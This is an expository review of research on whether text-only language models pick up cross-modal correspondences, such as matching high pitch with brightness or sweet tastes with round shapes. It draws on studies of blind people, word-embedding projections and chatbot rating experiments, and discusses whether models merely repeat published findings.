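Blind people make both of the matches for which language is the only obvious source. Researchers also tested both with words, by asking which colour is heavier or how well an adjective fits some music. Most of the failures came from tasks in which people responded to unlabelled movements or to objects in their hands. Correspondences that people learn from language may therefore show up mainly when the test is in language too. Only two results support this pattern, but if it holds, typed tests are well suited to finding such correspondences in a text-only model.

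### How far the comparison with a model goes

A blind person who hears the question about red and yellow already knows what heaviness feels like, and only has to learn from language how the unfamiliar colours relate to that sensation. A text-only model has never lifted anything, so it would have to learn about colour, weight and the link between them from text. None of these experiments tests whether that is possible.

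The comparison between blind people and language models is even weaker for pitch, because blind people can hear it. People born deaf would be a closer match. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites evidence that deaf adults, like blind ones, know a lot about the meanings of words for things they can't perceive, but this knowledge doesn't necessarily include cross-modal correspondences.

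The same paper describes research in which blind people's brains responded differently to "rainbow", which they can't perceive, than to "freedom", which nobody can perceive, or "rain", which they can hear and feel. Blind people therefore seem to distinguish things they have experienced from things they have only been told about. A text-only model learns about both rain and rainbows only from text.

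Blind people may also be unusually good at learning from language. In people blind from birth, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests that this may help them understand complicated sentences. If so, they could learn more from words alone than sighted people would. But a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read or hear in a lifetime, and might detect patterns too faint for any person to notice. It might therefore learn correspondences from text that blind people don't learn from language.

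Those limits seem to concern fine details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites research in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* similarly found that blind people share much of sighted people's knowledge of objects and animals, but that the finer details differ in ways that fit blind people's experience of touch and movement. A text-only model has no such experience from which to learn details that words leave out.

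Researchers could use the match between pitch and texture to compare blind people with text-only models. Blind people pair higher notes with smoother or softer surfaces, perhaps because they depend more on touch. Sighted people don't make this match, and they wrote most of the text that models learn from. A text-only model should therefore lack the match too, even though it has never seen anything either.

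## How written language can carry a correspondence

A text-only model can link high notes with bright lights only if something in its training text links them. Writers may use one word for both, or put a word for one near a word for the other. They may also use the two words in similar sentences without putting them together, or connect both with a third thing, such as a small silver bell. Real text mixes these routes, but they need different tests.

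### One word for two senses

English speakers call notes and shelves "high", tones and lamps "bright", and knives and cheeses "sharp". Such words may affect how people judge objects. *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity* (2026) describes an illusion in which people assume that brightly coloured objects weigh less, perhaps because "light" can mean both pale and easy to lift.

Some models tie a word's different meanings together more closely than others. The simplest text-only models, called word embeddings, give each word one vector for all its uses, so the vector for "high" combines its uses with shelves, notes, prices and hopes. A language model can represent these uses separately.

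In *Contrastive Projection* (2026), researchers gave a language model pairs of sentences that used "cold", "sharp", "bright" or "heavy" literally or metaphorically. They examined which words the model was moving towards partway through its processing. The literal uses led to words for physical things. Metaphorical "cold" and "heavy" led to words about emotion, "sharp" to words about social tone and "bright" to words about intelligence. None of these uses concerns sound, but the results show that a model can process two senses of a word differently.

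### Words in the same sentence

A sentence such as "the fire was red hot" puts a colour next to a temperature. The psychologist Max Louwerse argues that ordinary patterns of wording encode many of the relations people perceive in the world. For example, *The organization of semantic associations between senses in language* (Alvarado, Velasco and Salgado, 2024) reports that Louwerse and a colleague recovered rough maps from text by measuring how similarly writers used the names of cities.

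Even word order may carry information about height. *A Taste of Words* (Louwerse and Connell, 2011) describes experiments in which people judged pairs of words such as "attic" and "basement", printed one above the other. People's speed and accuracy depended partly on how well the printed positions matched the real ones and partly on how often people write the two words in that order.

To study the senses, Louwerse and Connell took 423 adjectives and counted how often each pair appeared in a trillion-word collection of text with no more than three words between the two. A factor analysis of the counts produced three groups, which roughly matched hearing, taste with smell, and sight with touch. The hearing group contained 84 per cent of the words that people mainly associate with hearing and 10 per cent of the others. But the analysis didn't separate taste from smell or sight from touch, which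 people do easily.

In Louwerse's theory, once some words are tied to experience, others can get much of their meaning from their links with those words. He and Connell suggest that language gives people a quick, rough idea of a meaning, and imagined perception then fills in the detail. When people verified properties of objects, the three groups of words derived from text better explained their fast answers, while the five senses better explained their slow ones. A text-only model has only the links between words, so the theory gives more reason to expect it to learn the rough idea than the detail.

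Word vectors may hold more detail than these counts did. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) trained a program to predict, from a word's vector, how strongly people associate the word with each of 11 kinds of sensory and bodily experience, and its errors were small. However, the program learned what to look for from human ratings. A model could also learn that "shrill" describes sounds and "tiny" describes sights without learning that the two go together.

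### Similar sentences and third words

Two words can become linked without appearing together. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) gives the example of "Southern cooking uses green tomatoes" and "Southern cooking uses unripe tomatoes". Word embedding models learn by predicting which words appear near each other, so "green" and "unripe" end up with similar vectors because they have the same neighbours. Likewise, if writers call both tinkling sounds and glittering surfaces "delicate", the vectors for "tinkling" and "glittering" will move closer together.

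The other indirect route goes through a third word. "White" appears with "snow" in sentences like "the forest was white with snow", and "snow" appears elsewhere with "cold", so a model could link "white" with "cold". It could link high pitch with small size in the same way, because writers describe mice as squeaking and as small. This is the written counterpart of a statistical correspondence.

### Measuring a link by projection

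Words that are close together in a word embedding may be related in almost any way. Even opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are often close, because people use them in similar sentences. Closeness is therefore a poor guide to which end of a scale a word belongs to, and a correspondence matches particular ends of two scales.

Semantic projection deals with this problem by subtracting one end of the scale from the other to get a direction, *d*. Van Paridon and colleagues divide a word's score on that direction by the length of the word's vector, *w*, so that a long vector alone doesn't produce an extreme score. The result, (*w* · *d*) / (|*w*| |*d*|), is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *d*, which runs from −1 to 1.

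Suppose "hot" is (2, 5), "cold" is (−2, 5), "red" is (4, −3) and "blue" is (−3, 4). These vectors are invented, and real ones have hundreds of numbers. Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives (4, 0), which has length 4, and both colour vectors have length 5. The cosine between this difference and "red" is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8, and for "blue" it is −12 / (5 × 4) = −0.6, so this measure pairs red with hot and blue with cold.

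Comparing the colours with "hot" alone would give the wrong answer, −0.26 for "red" and 0.52 for "blue". The second number in these vectors might reflect how often a word appears in talk about the weather. "Hot", "cold" and "blue" all score highly on it, so "blue" looks similar to "hot" until the subtraction cancels out that number.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested the method on GloVe, a word embedding trained on about 42 billion words of web text. They chose 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and size or cities and cost, and asked 25 people to rate the items in each. They used three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and averaged the nine differences so that the scale depended less on any one pair of opposites.

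The median correlation between the projections and people's ratings was .47. The correlation was highest for first names rated by gender (.94) and lowest for cities rated by cost (−.15). When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median fell to .06. With BERT, an early language model that adjusts its vectors to context, they got a median of .42.

These correlations show that text contains facts about objects, such as which animals are large. The same calculation can test for a cross-modal correspondence if the word relates to one sense and the scale to another.

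### Colour words and the ratings of blind people

van Paridon and colleagues applied projection to colour. They used ratings that other researchers had collected from 20 sighted people and 12 people blind from birth, who had placed nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold–hot, soft–hard and unripe–ripe. They then projected the same colour words onto the same scales in several word embeddings.

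Projections from an embedding trained on American fiction fitted the ratings best. A one-standard-deviation increase in the projection was associated with an increase of .68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and .46 in blind people's. The fit may be weaker for blind people partly because they agreed less with one another.

Word pairs that come readily to mind explain only part of this result. In a word-association study, for example, 18 per cent of people responded to "unripe" with "green". When van Paridon and colleagues adjusted for such associations, the effects fell only to .58 and .37.

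Embeddings trained on fiction did better than those trained on an equal amount of transcribed speech or on a collection of web text about ten times larger. Van Paridon and colleagues suggest this is because fiction has more idioms such as turning blue with cold, green with jealousy or red with anger. But in a survey of 100 students, those who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the fiction embedding's. The students may have had too much language and culture in common for extra reading to make a difference.

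To find out where the colour associations came from, the researchers removed sentences from the fiction, trained new embeddings on what was left, and compared the new projections with people's ratings.

| Possible source | What they removed | Effect on the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A colour word and a scale word together, as in "red hot" | Every sentence containing both | No meaningful change |
| A colour word with a relative of the scale word, as in "white with snow" | Every sentence containing one of the ten nearest neighbours of a scale word | Clear drop |
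| Something that people connect with both, such as a banana for yellow and ripe | Every sentence containing one of 242 words that students had suggested | Largest drop |
| Similar sentences, as with "green tomatoes" and "unripe tomatoes" | Nothing, because the text would have shrunk about tenfold | Not tested |

The 242 words came from another 100 students, who answered questions such as "What is something that is red and fast?" That is less than one word for each pair of a colour and an adjective, so the drop is surprisingly large and suggests that colour associations depend heavily on chains through third words. However, van Paridon and colleagues do not report removing an equal number of sentences at random for comparison, so some of the drop may come from having less text.

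The lack of change in the first row also reflects the word embeddings more than the text. As van Paridon and colleagues point out, their training method gives words similar vectors when they have similar neighbours, not when they appear near each other. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so learning that "hot" often follows "red" directly improves its predictions. Sentences of this kind could therefore affect a language model more than they affected these embeddings.

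The first row is also weak evidence against the idiom explanation, since the removed sentences included ones such as "he turned blue with cold". But "green with jealousy" would presumably have remained, because the scale used the word "jealous", not "jealousy".

Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, again conclude that the statistical structure of language contains these associations. Showing that people learn them from that structure would take a different kind of experiment. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* proposes controlling how often people encounter a colour together with a concept, then testing their associations.

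The overall fit also combines scales of different kinds. Cold–hot and soft–hard link colour with touch, but unripe–ripe mostly reflects the colours of fruit. On the light–heavy scale, the word "light" could have helped, because people also use it for pale colours.

### High, booming and large

Alvarado and colleagues looked for links among all five senses. They used the same 423 adjectives as Louwerse and Connell, with word vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news. They measured how close each adjective was to the adjectives of every other sense.

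Some words are close to nearly all the words for another sense. "Pulsing", for example, mainly describes touch but is close to most words for sounds. Alvarado and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the word's average distance from all the words for the other sense. A result below 1 means that two words are closer than usual. "Reverberating" and "rippling" scored 0.48, while "audible" and "bronze" scored 1.20. They kept the 1,206 closest pairs out of 60,265 and used a program to find groups of words with many links among them.

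One group contained "tinkling", "jingling", "whistling" and "cooing" along with "shimmering", "glistening" and "brilliant". This looks like the match between high pitch and brightness, and it doesn't depend on using the word "bright" for both sound and light. But most of these words describe pleasant things, and the researchers labelled the group "Beauty". "Shrill" and "whining", which describe high-pitched but unpleasant sounds, were in a group labelled "Irritation".

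People tend to match sour tastes with high notes, but the network grouped "sour" with unpleasant words such as "ugly" and "painful", with no close links to high-pitched sounds. This suggests that pleasantness matters more than pitch in this network. The groups are also fairly loose. When the researchers changed their method, only about half of the words in the "Beauty" group stayed together on average.

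The evidence on height is worse. "High" was linked to only one word from another sense, "booming", while "low" was linked to "quiet" and "mild". Booming sounds are usually low in pitch, so the link between "high" and "booming" is the opposite of the pitch-height mapping. Loudness is a more likely explanation, since people also use "high" and "low" to describe how loud a sound is. Alvarado and colleagues call the evidence for pitch and height unclear. "Booming" was also linked to "big" and "large", which fits the match between low pitch and large size but could again reflect loudness.

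This result doesn't show that text lacks the pitch-height mapping. The network contained no adjectives that mean only high-pitched or low-pitched, and the single vector for "high" mixes its musical uses with all the others. The method also relies on closeness between vectors, which is a poor way to tell opposites apart. Projecting words for sounds onto a line from words for low positions to words for high ones would be a better test.

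Alvarado (2024), in *Emotional Significance in Cross-Cultural Semantic Crossmodal Correspondences*, built similar networks for English, Dutch, Italian, Turkish and Chinese. Only 25 links appeared in more than one language family. Several concerned weather, such as warmth and sunshine. Others connected pleasant words with each other or unpleasant words with each other, such as "noisy", "dirty" and "smelly".

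The small overlap is weak evidence that languages carry different correspondences. The Chinese network had only 80 words and the Turkish one 155, and Alvarado relied mostly on machine translation to compare them. The role of pleasantness is better supported, because in all five languages, the groups within the network differed reliably in pleasantness.

### Sweet sounds and sour smells

Synaesthetic metaphors are phrases such as "a sweet sound", in which a word from one sense describes another. They can carry correspondences in text if their meanings match what the correspondences predict. Mori and Akita (2026) tested this with 60 phrases in *The Meanings of Synesthetic Metaphors Closely Align With Crossmodal Correspondences*. For example, they asked one group of Americans what kind of sound "a sweet sound" is, and another group what kind of sound matches a sweet taste. Both groups answered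 on five scales, including quiet–loud and low-pitched–high-pitched.

Across all the phrases and scales, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of .89. The agreement is strong, but nobody heard or tasted anything, and both groups read the word "sweet", so some of them may have been answering nearly the same question.

For sounds, the two groups agreed more closely on how good or loud a sound was than on its pitch. Similarly, in the network of Alvarado and colleagues, pleasantness and loudness could explain most of the apparent links with pitch. Text may therefore convey whether a sound is pleasant or loud more clearly than whether it is high or low.

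Common phrases also matched the correspondences slightly less closely than unusual ones. People took "a sour smell" to be dirty and stale, probably because they thought of rotten food, but they matched a sour taste with a cleaner, fresher smell. Common phrases appear most often in training text, so a model could learn the wrong associations from them. However, the correlation between how conventional a phrase is and how far it departs from the correspondence was only .14.

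### Controlling for shared words

Researchers have several ways to deal with the shared-word problem.

The simplest test uses a match that English doesn't name with one word. People match high pitch with small size, but "high" otherwise goes with large amounts, as in high prices and high numbers. A model that relied only on the word would call high notes large, so a model that calls them small must be relying on something else. Word vectors provide similar evidence by linking "booming" with "large", but this result needs a control for loudness.

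Researchers can also avoid shared words by choosing a separate vocabulary for each sense. Alvarado and colleagues cite an experiment in which people sorted high and low tones while reading an irrelevant word. "Day" and "night" interfered with their answers, as "white" and "black" did, even though people don't describe notes as "day" or "night". In another experiment, people sorted words such as "squeak" and "drone" faster when the words appeared inside a fitting shape.

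*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) ran a similar test on metaphors. It compared words for size, from "microscopic" to "colossal", with words for importance, from "trivial" to "momentous", and found that a model arranged the two sets in matching ways. It also tested argument as war and ideas as food, but not pitch.

For pitch, a researcher could project "squeak" and "rumble" onto a line from "basement" to "attic". This would keep "high" and "low", which describe both pitch and height, out of the test but not out of the training text. Writers often describe "a low rumble", which brings "rumble" closer to "low" and so perhaps to "basement". The test words would also need to vary in loudness and pleasantness separately from pitch, since a pair such as "shriek" and "murmur" differs in both pitch and loudness.

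Comparing languages would help test whether a model links pitch with height only because the training text uses the same word for both. Dolscheid and colleagues note that Turkish speakers describe pitch in terms of thickness, so if a model trained only on Turkish still put high notes in high positions, a shared word couldn't explain it. Alvarado built networks for both languages but did not make this comparison.

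The most direct control is to filter the training text, as van Paridon and colleagues did for colour. A researcher could remove every sentence that uses "high", "low", "rise" or "fall" for pitch, train a model on the rest and test whether it still places "squeak" above "rumble". If it did, the model would have to be using less direct evidence, such as descriptions of birds overhead and engines below. The researcher would also need to compare it with a model trained on text cut by the same amount, because removing any large set of sentences could weaken the result.

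As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested the pitch-height mapping in a text-only model while controlling for shared words. In the closest work, *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026), three chatbots rated invented words on nine scales, including elevation but not pitch, to find out what individual letters suggest. The evidence that text carries correspondences therefore comes mainly from studies of colour, and the pitch-height mapping, which psychologists have studied most, remains largely untested.

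## What models answer when asked about pitch, colour and taste

Researchers can also ask a language model the questions that psychologists ask people. The model can't hear a note or taste sugar, so they describe the stimulus in words or numbers. They write a note as "587 Hz", a taste as "sour", and a colour as a hex code that specifies the exact shade, such as #FF0000 for pure red. They then compare the model's answers with those of people, who usually heard, tasted or saw the real thing.

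Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, compare learning about perception from text to landing on a deserted planet and trying to work out, from the archive of text left there, how its inhabitants perceived the world. They argue that a model's answers give a lower bound on how much text reveals about perception, because the information must be in the text if a text-only model answers as people do, and may still be there for a better model to find if it doesn't.

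Most of this research used OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. The text-only models' successes are still evidence about what text contains, but the failures are weak evidence about what newer models can do.

### Similarity within each sense

Marjieh and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which learned from text, and GPT-4, which also learned from images. They asked each model to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. Every prompt described the task, gave three example pairs with people's ratings, and ended with a new pair and a blank for its rating. They collected ten ratings for each pair, averaged them, and correlated the averages with human data. They call the six domains modalities, although four involve hearing.

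| Domain | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 notes over two octaves | .92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | .89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | .84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | .57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | .54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | .42 | GPT-3.5 |

GPT-4's lower figure for consonants is close to the highest that the human data allowed. When the researchers split their participants into two halves, the halves correlated at .95 for pitch but only .63 for consonants.

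Arithmetic may partly explain the higher figures. A model that reads two loudness levels in decibels can subtract one from the other. It can also calculate the distance between two notes in semitones, which is 12 × log₂(*f*₂ / *f*₁), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are their frequencies. For 587.3 and 987.8 hertz, this comes to 9 semitones. To check whether the models were looking frequencies up in a table of standard notes, Marjieh and colleagues shifted each frequency randomly by a tenth of a semitone. The correlations stayed between .86 and .95, which makes a lookup table unlikely, but a model could still calculate the distance between the altered notes.

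The models' similarity ratings for pitch rose sharply when two notes were 12 semitones, or one octave, apart. Western listeners also hear such notes as especially alike. The researchers used multidimensional scaling, which turns similarity ratings into a map with similar items close together. The map of GPT-3's ratings was a spiral that made one full turn per octave, as in psychologists' usual picture of pitch. However, the researchers had first averaged the ratings of all pairs the same distance apart, which removed any irregularities. The spiral therefore adds little to the finding that similarity falls with distance and rises again at the octave.

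The models compared notes only with other notes, so none of this shows a match between pitch and space. If the spiral were turned upside down, with the low notes at the top, every distance between notes would stay the same, so the ratings can't show which end is "high". To test the pitch-height mapping, a researcher would have to ask about notes and positions together.

When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the hex codes with ordinary colour names, the correlation between GPT-4's similarity judgements and people's fell only slightly, to .79. When they replaced each colour with a list of words that 17 people had associated with it, the correlation was still .53. A model can therefore recover part of the similarity between colours from their word associations alone, which fits the evidence from word embeddings that colour associations depend on third words.

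The closest follow-up on newer models is *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026), which examined the models' internal representations instead of their answers. It found that notes lay along a smooth arc partway through processing in models such as Qwen 3, but this again concerns the order of notes within pitch. The paper also quotes some phrases from the models' descriptions of single notes, including "bright, clear sound" for middle C and "very sharp and clear quality" for a note more than an octave higher. These phrases apply words from other senses to sounds, but a few descriptions of single notes can't show whether the models associate higher notes with greater brightness.

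### Thick notes and bright notes

Siedenburg and Saitis (2023), in *The language of sounds unheard*, came closer to testing cross-modal correspondences because they had ChatGPT rate sounds using adjectives, and English speakers borrow most of their adjectives for sound from other senses. They asked it to rate notes from eight orchestral instruments, each in a low, middle and high register, on 20 scales, including "deep, thick, heavy" and "sparkling, brilliant, bright". They repeated this in 50 separate chats per instrument and compared the average ratings with those of 540 people who had heard the notes.

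The correlation was .86 for "deep, thick, heavy" and .81 for "sparkling, brilliant, bright", although ChatGPT rated the notes as brighter overall than people did. Ten more scales, including "shrill, harsh, noisy" and "woody", had smaller but reliable correlations. The correlations for the other eight, including "smooth, singing, sweet" and "pure, clear, clean", were not reliable.

Factor analysis found three underlying dimensions in both ChatGPT's ratings and people's, but the arrangement of the scales along those dimensions was almost uncorrelated between the two (−.07). Disagreement among people may explain some of the differences between their ratings and ChatGPT's on individual scales. On "brassy, metallic", for example, the typical correlation between two people's ratings was close to zero, compared with .72 between two chats.

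The result for "deep, thick, heavy" looks like the match between low pitch and thickness, which Dolscheid and colleagues found even in Dutch speakers. But each scale combined several words, and English speakers also call low notes "deep". The prompt also labelled the notes "low-register" and "high-register", so ChatGPT could have gone from "low" to "deep" without linking pitch to thickness or weight. Asking about thickness alone, with the pitch given in hertz, would be a cleaner test.

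Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found similarly uneven results in a much larger comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate about 4,442 words and compared the results with ratings from thousands of people. Some questions were about general properties, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or about movements of particular body parts.

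The correlations with people were above .50 for most of the general properties, but significantly lower for the senses and for movement. Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. They found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on any of the seven general properties. They found the same for only four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's text-only model, they found this for four general properties and for none of the senses or kinds of movement.

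These ratings suggest that the models answered less reliably about the senses in general, though the ratings don't measure correspondences. The models may have learned more about the senses than their answers show, since *Words that make SENSE* recovered similar ratings from word vectors.

### Tastes, shapes and colours

The most direct evidence that models make cross-modal matches comes from taste. A 2024 project by Motoki and others, cited in *Using LLMs in sensory service research* (Imschloss, Sarstedt and colleagues, 2025), found that ChatGPT generally matches tastes with colours and shapes as people do. The project consisted of twelve studies in English, Japanese and Spanish, using versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

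ChatGPT matched sweet and umami (savoury) tastes with round shapes, and bitter, salty and sour tastes with angular ones. The matches were stronger with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and stronger in English and Spanish than in Japanese. Only GPT-4o generally reproduced the human pattern for colours. It paired sweet with pink, sour with yellow, salty with white or blue, bitter with black and umami with red.

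The shape results are better evidence of what models can learn from text, because GPT-3.5 made the usual matches without having learned from images. Shared words could still explain some of these matches. English speakers call sour and salty foods "sharp", so a model could connect these tastes with angular shapes through that word. No such word obviously links sweetness with roundness, although a model might connect them because both are pleasant.

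GPT-4o's matches were also too strong. Its answers varied very little, and its average ratings for different shapes or colours were further apart than people's usually are. A model that has learned that people tend to match sweetness with pink may answer as though everyone always does.

Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024), in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, tested this with a much larger human sample. They surveyed 12,369 people in Japan, a third of whom answered each question. Each question showed one of 17 colours and asked people to choose the most fitting of ten words from one of eight categories, such as taste, emotion or rhythm. The researchers then asked six OpenAI models the same questions in Japanese, 100 times each with the options reordered, and counted how often each model chose the most popular human answer.

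GPT-3 scored close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o had a median score of around 40 per cent when it received the colours as numerical codes, and slightly over 50 per cent when it was shown them. Its median on taste was higher, at above 70 per cent with visible colours. Like the Japanese participants, it matched red with spicy and yellow with sour, while older models tended to choose "sweet" for both.

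GPT-4o did worse on emotions. People most often chose "sad" for blue, but no model did. But this scoring is harsh where people are divided. Some people associate red with sweetness as well as spiciness, but a model that chose "sweet" would get no credit.

People's answers were again more varied than the models'. Fukushima and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2.3 if all ten answers are equally common. The human median was about 1.9, and the models mostly scored lower. But the researchers had set the models to give their most probable answer every time, which suppresses variety, so it isn't surprising that the answers of more than 4,000 people varied more than those of a single model.

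*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* uses ratings instead of questions with a single right answer. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice", with each of 71 colours, and compared its 4,970 ratings with those of 720 people. The correlation averaged .67 across concepts but ranged from .08 to .93. Two halves of the human sample correlated at .93 on average. Showing GPT-4 all the colours first did not improve its average (.66), and averaging ten ratings raised it only slightly (.69).

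GPT-4 did worse on abstract concepts, but mainly because their colours are less specific. Abstractness no longer mattered once the analysis accounted for how strongly people tied each concept to a few particular colours. This is encouraging for the idea that models can learn correspondences from text, since pitch and taste, like abstract concepts, have no visible colour.

The study also points to a way that text can specify colours that have no ordinary name. Web pages contain hex codes alongside sentences about what the page shows, so a model can learn which exact shades go with which topics. Most mentions of notes, tastes and textures come with no such code. Colour may therefore be unusually easy to learn from text, and success with it may not carry over to other senses.

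A later study, *Color-taste associations for food in text-to-image models* (2025), tested programs that generate pictures from written descriptions. It reported that pictures of sweet foods contained less red when the description called the food bitter. But these programs learn from images, so they could have picked up the association from photographs of food.

### Comparing two things at once

Whether a match appears can depend on how the researcher asks the question. Imschloss and colleagues tested GPT-4o on marketing problems, including one about logo colour. People tend to associate blue with competence and red with excitement. When the researchers showed GPT-4o one logo at a time, it rated the blue brand's competence 4 out of 7 and the red brand's 3, without giving colour as a reason. When they showed it both logos together, it again rated the blue brand as slightly more competent, and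 its answer described blue as conveying trust and professionalism.

The same thing happened with music and scent. In an earlier experiment in a gift shop, customers were more satisfied when the music and scent were both energetic or both calming, such as slow music with lavender. GPT-4o predicted satisfaction of 5 out of 7 for fast music with either lavender or grapefruit, and 6 for slow music with either. When it compared two shops side by side, it preferred the one where music and scent matched.

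These were one-off demonstrations. Imschloss and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with published findings rather than with a new group of people, so they report no effect sizes. The difference between single and paired questions is still plausible, because correspondences are relative in people too. But a paired question also reveals what the researcher is interested in. If two logos differ only in colour, the model can infer that the question is about colour, and may then repeat what marketing websites say about it.

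### Have the models read the experiments?

The main objection to all of these results is that the models may be repeating published findings. A model that does so has learned a fact about people but may not have learned the correspondence itself.

This clearly happens with the most famous example, the bouba-kiki effect. Imschloss and colleagues showed GPT-4o a spiky shape and a rounded one and asked whether each suited "kiki" or "bouba". It made the usual choices and named the effect. *Hearing Like Humans?* gives stronger evidence from a more recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which matched recordings of the two names with the shapes almost perfectly across ten languages. Yet in another experiment, its judgements of sounds correlated at only .39 with people's. The researchers suggest that it probably recognized the two famous words instead of judging how they sounded.

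One safeguard is to use new items. In *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity*, Illion, Wang and Gabora asked 20 people, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 to invent words and draw an abstract image to fit each one. Other people, ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.0 then tried to match ten of the words with their images, given in random order. Guessing would give 10 per cent. The 25 people got about 20 per cent right, ChatGPT about 40 per cent and Gemini about 50 per cent, with 15 runs of each model.

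ChatGPT and Gemini can't have read the answers, because the words and images were new. However, both were best at matching pairs they had made themselves. On pairs that people had made, Gemini did better than people, but ChatGPT did not. The models also saw the images, so the results aren't evidence about learning from text alone. And a model that has read that *k* suits spiky shapes could apply that rule to the spelling of an invented word.

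Even when models are tested against new human data, they may have read about the patterns in those data. Siedenburg and Saitis used ratings published in early 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT's training text ended. They point out that some of the data used by Marjieh and colleagues were much older, such as the loudness data from 1978. But Marjieh and colleagues collected their pitch and consonant data themselves, and pitch still had the highest correlation. GPT-3 therefore can't have memorized the pitch ratings, but it could have read in introductions to music theory that notes an octave apart sound alike. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings of such notes, it mentioned the octave in 10 of 13 cases.

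Graded predictions are harder to get from a textbook. A psychologist may write that people match high notes with brightness, but is unlikely to say how much brighter a high flute note seems than a high oboe note. A model needs more than the general rule to predict such differences, so the 4,970 colour ratings and the 24 instrument sounds are more convincing than a single choice between "bouba" and "kiki". The objection still partly applies where researchers published the human ratings before the model's developers collected its training text.

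Differences between languages could help too. If speakers of two languages make different matches, a model that follows each group in its own language is probably relying on more than a single well-known finding. Marjieh and colleagues tested this with colour names in 103 British and 51 Russian participants. Russian speakers divide what English speakers call blue into *siniy* (darker) and *goluboy* (lighter), and GPT-4 did the same when asked in Russian. But it drew the boundary in a different place, choosing *siniy* for 18 of 330 colours, compared with 29 for people. Textbooks often discuss this difference, though, and it concerns names for colours rather than matches between senses.

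The twelve taste studies come closer, because they tested correspondences in three languages. However, the colour matches were similar in all three, as would happen if ChatGPT were repeating the same international literature in each. The shape matches were weaker in Japanese, but that would be evidence of learning from Japanese text only if Japanese speakers also made weaker matches. If they don't, ChatGPT may have learned less from Japanese.

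The table lists which safeguards each project used.

| Project | New items or human data | Graded ratings | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marjieh and colleagues | Yes, for pitch and consonants | Yes | English, plus Russian for colour names |
| Siedenburg and Saitis | Yes, human data newer than the training text | Yes | English |
| Twelve ChatGPT studies of taste | No, the five basic tastes | Yes, but more extreme than people's | English, Japanese, Spanish |
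| Fukushima and colleagues | No, partly published in 2021 | No, scored by the most popular word | Japanese |
| *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* | No, human data already published | Yes | English |
| Imschloss and colleagues | No | Single ratings, without human ones to compare | English |
| *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity* | Yes, invented words and images | No, scored by correct pairs | English |

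None of these projects could search the models' training text for the findings they were testing, because OpenAI and Google don't publish it. Some other developers do, including the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the text used to train its OLMo models. A researcher could ask such a model to match tastes with shapes, then search its training text for passages that describe the experiments.

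The search alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a journalist can describe an experiment without using any of the expected terms, and the model may not have relied on the passages the search does find. The researcher would also need to retrain the model without those passages and repeat the questions. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this for any cross-modal correspondence, or to have repeated the similarity and taste studies on the newest models.

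## How spelling can stand in for sound in the bouba-kiki effect

Writers can describe a high note or a bright light, but the bouba-kiki effect depends on how a word sounds, and a text-only model is trained only on written words. If such a model matches "kiki" with a spiky shape, and isn't just repeating accounts of the experiment from its training data, it must be relying on something in the spelling where people rely on sound.

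### Takete, maluma and newly hatched chicks

The Georgian psychologist Dimitri Uznadze studied these matches in the 1920s. He asked ten people to name six drawings using a list of 42 nonsense words. For four of the drawings, at least 40 per cent of the choices were for the same word, far more than guessing would produce. Wolfgang Köhler made the test famous in his 1929 book *Gestalt Psychology*, where he showed readers a rounded figure and a jagged one and asked which was "maluma" and which was "takete". He implied that most people would agree. In 2001, Ramachandran and Hubbard introduced the names "bouba" and "kiki" and put the agreement at 95 per cent.

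Ćwiek and colleagues (2022) tested 917 speakers of 25 languages with 10 writing systems. They found the bouba-kiki effect in most of the languages, but in Mandarin, Turkish, Romanian and Albanian, fewer than half of the answers fitted the pattern. They call their analysis conservative and don't conclude that speakers of those four languages lack the effect. People whose language uses the Roman alphabet were only marginally more likely to show the effect, so the round *b* and angular *k* of that alphabet can't explain much of it.

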